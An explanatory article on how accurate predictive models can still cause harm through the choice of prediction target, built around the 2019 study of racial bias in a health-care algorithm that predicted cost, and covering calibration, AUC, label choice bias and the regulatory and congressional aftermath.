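# How an Accurate Predictive Model Can Still Cause Harm: Prediction Targets and the Goals They Serve

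## From a goal to a prediction target, and what accuracy measures

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past records, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not yet know. Hospitals use such models to choose patients for extra care, and judges see their estimates when deciding on bail. Developers compare a model's estimates with outcomes recorded later and call the model accurate if the two agree. An accurate model can still cause harm because harm depends on what people do with the estimates, which accuracy does not measure. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes models that still distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, even after their use has left some patients worse off.

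### The chain from goal to effect

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients and runs a programme, with 100 places, in which nurses visit people at home, check their medicines and arrange their appointments. Several steps lie between the hospital's goal for the programme and what happens to patients. In most of these steps, staff replace something they cannot work with directly with something they can.

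| Step | Symbol | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | | Better health for the patients who need help most |
| Construct | Y* | Whether a patient will have a serious need for help in the coming year, which no record states |
| Target | Y | Whether the records show an emergency admission in that year (1 if so, 0 if not) |
| Score | R | The model's estimate of the chance that Y = 1, based on features X such as age, diagnoses and past visits |
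| Decision rule | T | Offer a place (T = 1) to the 100 patients with the highest scores, and none (T = 0) to the rest |
| Effect | Y(1), Y(0) | The patient's outcome with a place, and the same patient's outcome without one |

In the last row, Y(1) and Y(0) are what statisticians call potential outcomes. Because an admission is a bad outcome, a patient's benefit from a place is Y(0) − Y(1), and the average benefit among patients with the same features is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where E stands for the average. Nobody observes both terms for one patient, because the patient either gets the place or does not. (Strictly, the goal calls for the same difference in Y*, which is harder still to observe.) *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to separate two rules that are easy to confuse. One offers help where the untreated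 risk, E[Y(0) | X], is high, and the other where the benefit is high.

### Problem formulation

Instead of emergency admissions, the hospital could predict deaths, days spent in a hospital bed, or next year's bills. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) study this choice as "problem formulation", the work of turning a loose aim into a variable that a model can predict. They describe it as a negotiation in which data and budgets matter at least as much as anyone's view of what the project is for.

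Passi and Barocas draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American company. One of its subsidiaries collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and sold those details to dealers as "leads". Managers wanted better leads. After some argument, the staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved. The company had rough credit-score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and market analysis identified 500 as the key cutoff, so the target became whether a person's credit score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies", in which the staff replaced lead quality with financeability, then with dealers' decisions, and then with a credit score.

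The project failed because the models did little better than a coin flip for people near the 500 line. A very accurate classifier would have created another problem by dropping everyone below 500, including the kind of people some dealers had financed before, and its accuracy figures would not have reflected this. The matching version was not necessarily fairer. Passi and Barocas point out that it would have carried forward the dealers' existing biases, whereas the cruder target might have led dealers to consider people they had previously passed over.

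Prediction targets tend to come from data that institutions already record. Hospitals in the United States keep detailed billing data because insurers require it, and a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care predicted cost instead of illness. Liu and colleagues see this kind of substitution as a natural consequence of how institutions produce data rather than a result of naivety.

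### Discrimination and calibration

Once the target is fixed, developers mostly ask two things about the score. Discrimination is how well scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, with ties counting half:

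AUC = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) + ½ P(Rᵢ = Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Suppose two patients who were admitted had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who were not had scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each admitted patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The model ranks five pairs correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

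AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but every woman's estimated risk would then be far below 10%, the level at which guidance often favours the more extensive operation.

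Checking calibration reveals that error. A score is calibrated if, among people with an estimated risk of r, a share r have the outcome: E[Y | R = r] = r. If 200 of the hospital's patients have a score of 20%, about 40 of them should have an emergency admission. ADNEX was miscalibrated, as the validation data contained 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied. A model can also be calibrated but fail to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If 800 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have an emergency admission in the year, a model that gives every patient a score of 8% is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and the hospital can't use it to choose among patients.

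Calibration by group applies the check separately to, say, patients from two districts, A and B. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, write the condition as an equality, which here becomes

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

Suppose that 120 of the 200 patients with a score of 20% live in A and 80 live in B. If 24 patients from A and 16 from B are admitted, the rate is 20% in both and the condition holds. If 18 from A and 22 from B are admitted, the total is still 40 and the overall check still looks perfect, but the rates are 15% and 27.5%, so the condition fails. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which the rate in each group must also equal the score. They argue that without it, someone reading the scores has a reason to treat people with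 the same score differently depending on their group.

### What the formulas leave out

All of these definitions contain R and Y, and one also contains the group. None contains Y*, Y(1) or Y(0), so if need or benefit changes but the scores and recorded outcomes do not, every accuracy figure stays the same.

In the example of 200 patients, there are 24 admissions in A and 16 in B, so calibration by group holds. But district B might be far from the hospital, and sick people there might often stay at home. Serious need could then affect 30 of the 120 patients in A (25%) and 40 of the 80 in B (50%). Patients with equal scores would have very unequal needs, and a hospital that relied on the score would treat them alike. More validation against admissions cannot reveal this difference in need. As Passi and Barocas note, when the same faulty process labels both the training data and the test data,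 the test measures how well the model predicts the label.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the programme works. If the validation records date from before the programme began, the AUC and calibration plot are the same whether nurse visits prevent half of all admissions or none. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend imagining an oracle that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then listing the concerns that remain. The hospital's list would include the patients in district B and the question of whether the visits do any good.

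A high AUC can also mislead when the target is exactly right, because AUC averages over all pairs of patients, while the hospital acts only on the top of the list. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, give an example from organ transplantation, using the concordance index, a relative of AUC for survival times. A model ranks 100 candidates for one organ correctly, except that it puts the person who would gain least at the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the index is 0.98, but the organ goes to the worst possible recipient. They prove that no concordance short of perfect can by itself guarantee a better choice than picking at random. This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that real models are that bad at the top.

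The same arithmetic applies to the nurse programme. If the 100 patients with the highest scores will not be admitted, and the 800 who will be admitted come next, the AUC is 1 − 100/9,200, or about 0.99, yet every place goes to a patient the model should have ranked lower. A calibration plot would expose this particular failure, because the patients with the highest scores would have no admissions. This is a good reason to look at more than one measure.

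Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model should guide decisions, and that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. They recommend also reporting net benefit, which accounts for the harm of mistakes. At a decision threshold t, net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flags 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 if all 894 women were given the extensive operation. This comparison is closer to what a surgeon needs to know than an AUC of 0.91. But net benefit still counts recorded outcomes, and it treats every true positive as the same gain. The choice of threshold builds in an assumption about how much the operation helps.

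### When a prediction is enough

For some decisions that assumption is harmless. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, set out which ones with two toy cases. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. Someone in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Writing u for the payoff, which depends on the decision T and the outcome Y, the value of changing the decision splits into two terms:

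du/dT = ∂u/∂T + (∂u/∂Y)(∂Y/∂T)

The term ∂u/∂T is the direct payoff from the decision T. For an umbrella, this payoff depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires predicting the outcome Y. The other term, the causal one, depends on the effect of the decision on the outcome, ∂Y/∂T, and estimating that effect requires causal inference. The causal term is zero for an umbrella because umbrellas do not affect the weather. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so only the causal term remains.

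The ovarian decision is fairly close to an umbrella problem, since the choice of operation does not change whether the tumour was already malignant. Deciding how many hospital beds to staff in January is also fairly close to one. The nurse programme is much more like a rain dance, because its purpose is to change Y. A visit that does not change Y wastes a place on the programme, however sick the patient is.

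Obermeyer and colleagues observe that finding the patients who would gain most from such a programme is a causal problem, and that health systems turn it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption may be true of a given programme, but a model's accuracy is not evidence for it. Suppose a place in the programme would lower one patient's risk of admission from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. A perfectly accurate estimate of untreated risk would rank the first patient higher, even though the second would benefit four times as much.

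Even the main worked example in *Prediction Policy Problems* relies on an assumption of this kind. It concerns 98,090 Medicare patients who had a hip or knee replacement in 2010. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so it is futile for someone who will die within the year. The model predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the surgery itself might have caused those deaths. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. In a simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients at lower risk avoided 10,512 futile procedures a year across Medicare, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

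That is a good case for prediction, provided the patients at highest risk of dying were not also the ones who would gain the most from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this worry in a footnote and check it indirectly, finding that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. The check is reasonable, but it relies on evidence about benefit that the model's accuracy could not provide.

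Untreated risk is difficult to predict from past records because they mix people who received help with people who did not. A model that ignores treatment estimates what *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls risk "under current care". A patient may have a low score because similar patients have always had good treatment. Guerdan and colleagues therefore class finding people who would be at high risk without help as a causal task, even without considering who would benefit from help.

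An accurate model can therefore go wrong in four ways. The proxy may be biased, differing from the construct more in one group than in another. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The target may count outcomes only up to a certain date. Treatment may have changed the outcomes the model learned from, or may change them once the model is in use. Finally, whoever sets the decision rule may mistake a person's risk for how much that person would benefit from treatment.

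## Predicting cost when the goal is to find the sickest patients

The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness is probably the best-documented case of a biased proxy. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of it in October 2019, outside researchers who suspected that a commercial algorithm was biased could usually see only its outputs. This team had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the scores with both what patients went on to cost and how sick they were. At a given score, Black and White patients cost about the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

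### The programme and the score

The study took place at a large academic hospital with a "high-risk care management" programme. Like the nurse visits in the earlier example, the programme gave patients with complex health needs extra attention, through dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so health systems use scores to decide who gets in. By industry estimates, US organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

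The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital ranked patients by the result. Ziad Obermeyer, the emergency physician who led the study, said in *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, a 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast interview, that the hospital did this three times a year.

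The hospital automatically identified patients ranked above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them. The hospital did not consider patients below the 55th percentile.

The sample consisted of primary care patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015 under risk-based contracts, under which a hospital bears part of the financial risk of its patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and reported no other race or ethnicity. Most patients appear in more than one year, so the data cover 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All of them had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain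 the differences that follow. Commercial plans covered 71.2% of them, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, covered the rest.

### Equal costs and unequal health

The score looks fair or unfair depending on the outcome used to check it.

| Outcome, among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
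| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly calibrated by group. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than White patients with similar scores, so if anything the algorithm slightly underestimated their costs. But the scores were not calibrated by group for health, since at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

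Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using clinical trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Black patients also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

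Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. In the words of the study, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health system spends $5,000 a year per condition on White patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A perfect predictor of cost then gives the same score, $20,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. The Black patient is sicker, but checking the cost predictions for errors would not reveal the problem.

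This bias is easy to miss in simple averages. Black patients in the sample had slightly higher average scores than White patients (52nd percentile compared with 50th) and higher average costs ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). But they averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients, which is 58% more illness by this count with only 12% more spending. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores, which is true only when they are compared with equally sick White patients.

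The problem came from using the algorithm to predict cost, so leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent it. Adding race would have changed little, because at a given score, knowing a patient's race added almost no information about cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe two broad possible reasons the health system spent less on Black patients, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. Poorer patients, even with insurance, may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. At the study hospital, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs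 for emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern that fits either explanation.

More than a third of the $1,801 gap came from differences in which conditions patients had, not from unequal treatment of the same disease. When Obermeyer and colleagues held constant the specific illnesses, rather than just their number, the gap fell to $1,144. But a list of illnesses does not capture severity, and the laboratory results suggest that Black patients' diabetes and hypertension were more severe.

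The count of conditions is itself a proxy for health. It includes a condition only after a doctor diagnoses and records it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. Fewer visits mean fewer chances of a diagnosis, so the real gap in health could be larger than the measured one. But Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which could add diagnoses and make the measured gap larger than the real one. The laboratory results are a useful check because they do not depend on a diagnosis code, although they exist only for people whose doctors ordered the tests. Five different measures agree with the count, so recording habits are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

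The programme might also have improved the health of the patients it enrolled, which would distort any comparison between scores and later health. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's most widely quoted result comes from a simulation that starts with the patients above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7% were Black. The simulation repeatedly swaps a White patient above the cutoff for a Black patient below it who has more chronic conditions, stopping when the next Black patient in line is no sicker than the White patient they would replace. The swaps raise the Black share of the group to 46.5%, which means that about 29 of every 100 places go from White to Black patients.

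The abstract describes this as a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread. The figure is the Black share of the patients the hospital would automatically identify for the programme, not the share of Black patients who would get a place. Many of the patients identified did not enrol.

The simulation also relies on assumptions that make 46.5% a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. It uses the conditions patients had in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance. And it replaces White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients. If a White patient with two conditions is just above the cutoff, and a Black patient with four and a White patient with five are just below it, the simulation gives the place to the Black patient, even though the second White patient is sicker. Ranking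 everyone by number of conditions would bring in many such White patients, so the Black share would very probably be below 46.5%.

The simulation also relies on the health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. It is best read as a measure of the size of the health gap at the cutoff. The study's experiment with different targets gives a better estimate of what a hospital could do.

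### Three targets for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third.

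For the 3% of patients each model scored highest, the table shows their share of all costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in the test data, and the percentage who were Black.

| Target of the model | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
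| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on, but all three did fairly well on every outcome, differing by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of the first three columns. But the Black share of the top group varies by 12.6 points and nearly doubles from the first model to the third. Obermeyer and colleagues call this sort of disparity "label choice bias", since "label" is another word for the target.

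They describe the models' performance as "notably similar", which slightly overstates the similarity. The patients chosen by the third model had 41% more of the chronic conditions than those chosen by the first (14.8% compared with 10.5%). A hospital that tested how well a cost model identified illness would have had some warning, but the industry didn't usually test models that way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Of the three models, the one that chose the lowest share of Black patients does best on that measure.

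A difference in the share of Black patients selected shows that the choice of target affects who gets into the programme, but it doesn't by itself establish which target is right. The case against predicting total cost also depends on the health data and on the programme's purpose.

The best defence of the cost target is that the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. If the hospital had wanted only to find its most expensive patients, an algorithm calibrated on cost for both groups would have served it well.

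According to evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that send people to hospital. They increase spending on primary care and help at home, and they do not reduce spending across the board. The money a programme can hope to save is therefore mostly in the avoidable-cost column. In that column, the model trained on avoidable cost scores 21.5%, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and it also selects more Black patients. The model that predicts chronic conditions almost matches the total-cost model, at 18.2%. Saving money was thus a weak reason for this hospital to rank patients by total cost.

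Avoidable cost is also an imperfect target. Some emergency visits would happen no matter what a nurse did. Patients who have trouble seeing a regular doctor may also use the emergency department more, so access to care affects avoidable cost too, though differently from how it affects total cost.

### What doctors corrected

Doctors reviewed many of the patients, so the score did not decide every case. They could have noticed that someone was sicker than the score suggested. To see whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those selected in four simulations that filled the same number of places. Two of the simulations kept the actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the original score and changed only which patients in that percentile were enrolled. The other two did not use the original score.

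| Way of filling the places | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

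Random selection among patients with the same score, regardless of race or anything else about them, would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, compared with 19.2% in the group actually selected. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may be too favourable, because their statistical test gives a P value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

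In the last column, the enrolled patients account for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about what a lottery among patients with the same scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have nearly doubled that figure. It would also have raised the Black share of enrolled patients to 26.9%, most of the way to the 29.2% from abandoning the cost score altogether. Human judgment therefore had a lot of room to improve on the algorithm, even with the original scores in place.

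The comparison shows that having doctors review the scores, as this hospital arranged it, did not remove the disparity. It is not a fair test of the doctors' judgment, though. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulations leave out, including which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors may have favoured patients who they thought would cooperate with a nurse, or who had problems a nurse could help with. They also did not have the predictions of chronic conditions that the simulation used.

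### The manufacturer's replication

All of these results come from one hospital, which may treat its patients differently from other hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

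The two sides then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

The replication is good evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital, and it is more convincing because the manufacturer had no incentive to find it. It doesn't cover people on Medicare, who made up more than a quarter of the original sample. The 84% figure measures only how much of the gap in recorded conditions disappeared in a test version of the algorithm, not any change in who enrolled at a hospital or in anyone's health.

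Even so, the result matters for the choice of remedy because it did not require adding race to the inputs or constraining the model to select equal shares of each group. The developers could also keep cost as part of the index. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to work with the manufacturer, without pay, on a better measure of health for a future version of the product.

### What happened after 2019

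The study did not name the algorithm, but news reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York regulators reacted at once. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the heads of the state's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Both reports cover only the opening of the inquiry.

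Optum defended the algorithm in a statement to Healthcare Finance News. It thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", but called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. It argued that cost was only one of many pieces of information a customer should use to select patients. Government Technology reported that the product also had more than 600 clinical measures for finding gaps in patients' care.

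This defence has some merit, since the hospital chose to rank patients by the cost score and set the two cutoffs. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that developers marketed these tools for finding people who would get sick. A hospital that bought one for that purpose was not obviously misusing it. Optum was also more cooperative than its statement suggests. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported in 2019 that the company was already working with the researchers on a fix.

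Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment when Scientific American asked about the findings. In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to five large insurers, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms (Park, 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

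The publicity led several private and government-backed insurers to ask Obermeyer's team to examine their algorithms. In the 2023 interview, Obermeyer said that every cost predictor they checked was biased, and that the same kind of fix worked or would probably work. He gave no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that the pattern was common. He was more surprised by how little oversight he found. Most organisations had no list of the algorithms they used and no one responsible for them. When his team suggested making a list and measuring how well each algorithm worked, they usually said it sounded like a lot of work.

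It is hard to establish whether hospitals still use cost predictors in this way. The fullest public discussion was at a February 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). Obermeyer told the senators that he had worked with the manufacturer's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm and make it much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear what has happened" since, including whether the company was still selling the original version. He added that none of the companies with similar products had publicly said they had stopped using them.

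Obermeyer's written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), states that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers still present cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". He was less definite when Wyden pressed him at the hearing, saying that he believed the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence of their withdrawal. This is an informed opinion from someone who had worked with insurers and regulators, but it isn't a survey of the market.

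The hearing also produced a somewhat doubtful claim that 100 million patients were still facing discrimination. Obermeyer cited a 2019 estimate that cost predictors affected decisions about 150 million patients a year. Wyden asked whether it would be fair to say that 100 million still faced discrimination, and then told his colleagues that this was Obermeyer's judgment, although Obermeyer had not endorsed the figure. The 150 million were all the people the algorithms scored, most of whom would not have qualified for extra help under any target.

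Wyden (2024) said in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* that the Department of Health and Human Services did not yet oversee these systems. At the hearing, Obermeyer proposed that developers be required to state exactly what their algorithms predict, and that someone independent test those predictions on new data, both overall and for legally protected groups.

Obermeyer (2025) returned to the idea in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, arguing to the House committee that the Food and Drug Administration should judge medical AI by whether it predicts what its developers say it does. He added in a footnote that measuring a tool's effect on patients' health requires a randomised trial.

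An honestly labelled cost predictor would pass that test because it would predict cost accurately for Black and White patients alike, which is more or less what Optum said in its defence in 2019. Hospitals would have to protect patients by reading the label and deciding not to use predicted cost as a measure of need. Obermeyer told the senators that clear labels would help educate buyers. That hope is sensible, but many of the buyers he had met could not say which algorithms they were running.

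By 2026 the outlook for federal oversight had not improved much. In June, in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study. KFF's summary emphasises that the usefulness and fairness of AI depend on the context of the data, however precise the analysis. His 2024 testimony is more specific about cost predictors. In November, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warned that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were developing ways to detect inequity, while the federal government was narrowing its requirements. Runquist therefore offers the executives who buy these tools a pre-purchase checklist and contract clauses.

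Runquist also notes that bias against Black patients has been studied most and that the evidence has gaps for other groups. The mechanism in the 2019 study should apply more widely. In his 2024 Senate testimony, Obermeyer argues that cost predictors will underestimate the needs of any group that gets less care than it needs, including poorer and rural patients. However, the 2019 study compared only Black and White patients. At the same hearing, Mark Sendak, a physician who develops AI tools at Duke University, said there were almost no empirical studies of whether algorithms now in use are biased against people with disabilities.

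## How errors in the recorded outcome pass into an accurate model

Most recorded outcomes are partly wrong as measures of what an organisation cares about, and many of the errors do little damage. What matters is whether the error follows a pattern that the features can reveal. With enough data, a good model's score comes close to the average recorded outcome among people with the same features. If the error is e = Y − Y*, that average has two parts:

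E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

Suppose that typing mistakes raise some patients' recorded need and lower others', regardless of who the patients are. The errors then average zero at every X, so the best prediction of the record is also the best prediction of the construct. The developers need more data but can keep the same target. Because they test the model against noisy records, their accuracy figures will understate how well it predicts the construct.

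Yes-or-no outcomes are slightly different, because a mistake can only turn a yes into a no or the reverse. Suppose the records miss 20% of patients with a serious need and wrongly show a need for 5% of the others. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.05 + 0.75 P(Y* = 1 | X)

A patient with a true risk of 40% gets a score of 35%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 12.5%. The scores are wrong but in the right order, and anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true risks. Guerdan and colleagues call this uniform error and consider it less of a threat than error that varies with people's features. Error that varies with a feature such as race or gender is also called group-dependent error.

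Now suppose that the records miss half of the serious needs in district B, but still only 20% in district A. A patient in B with a true risk of 40% gets a score of 23%, while a patient in A with a true risk of 30% gets 27.5%. The model now ranks these patients in the wrong order, and more data of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty in their scores without correcting the order. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove an equivalent result for linear regression. If the error in the proxy is correlated with a feature, the model's errors in predicting the true outcome are generally correlated with that feature too.

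### A perfect predictor of cost

Suppose each patient's need is a number, and a health system spends exactly that amount on each patient in group A but only 0.7 times that amount on each patient in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital offers a place to anyone whose predicted cost is at least 7.

Patients in group A get a place if their need is at least 7. Patients in group B must have a need of at least 10, because their cost is 0.7 times their need and 0.7 × 10 = 7. A group B patient with a need of 9 costs 6.3 and is turned away, even though a group A patient with a need of 7 gets in.

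The model makes no errors on its target. It is also calibrated by group, since everyone with a score of 7 costs 7. For need, the corresponding averages are

E[need | R = 7, group A] = 7 and E[need | R = 7, group B] = 10

Better prediction cannot close this gap, because the model already predicts cost without error. A less accurate model might close it. Suppose the groups are the same size at every level of need, and the model's features reveal a patient's need but not the patient's group. The best the model can do is predict the average cost at each level, which is 0.85 times need. Its predictions are then too low for everyone in A and too high for everyone in B, so it fails calibration by group. But it admits patients from both groups at the same level of need, about 8.2.

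Leaving group membership out of the inputs is not enough to keep these errors out of a model's predictions. The care-management algorithm did not use race, but it did use past costs, which can carry much of the same information about who gets less care.

### Why ordinary validation does not reveal the error

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. They treat this as a distinct mechanism that is harder to detect than the others in the literature. Their examples come from health care, but they expect the same forces to operate in other sectors.

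The care-management programme is the best known of these cases. Its algorithm was well calibrated by race on the use of health care, and Mullainathan (2021), in slides for a talk, treated this as a clue to where the algorithm had gone wrong. Guerdan and colleagues also list work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on medical records as a proxy for strokes. A stroke is recorded only if the patient reaches a doctor and the doctor recognises it, so a model that predicts recorded strokes is partly predicting who gets care.

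Many forms of bias show up in a model's errors. If a developer has too little data on one group, predictions for that group will tend to be worse, and comparing error rates may reveal the problem. In the worked example, the error rates are zero in both groups, so comparing them reveals no bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation of the care-management algorithm would likewise have accepted cost as a reliable measure of use and cleared the model.

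The proxy can also look sensible, because sicker patients do cost more. If need in the worked example is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups, the correlation between cost and need is 0.94, which most developers would find reassuring. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the 2019 study's researchers called the mechanism pernicious partly because it "can arise from reasonable choices".

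### When more information makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a feature can make a model worse when its target is a proxy for the true outcome. Developers commonly include every feature they have, assuming that useful information will help and useless information will do no harm. They should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

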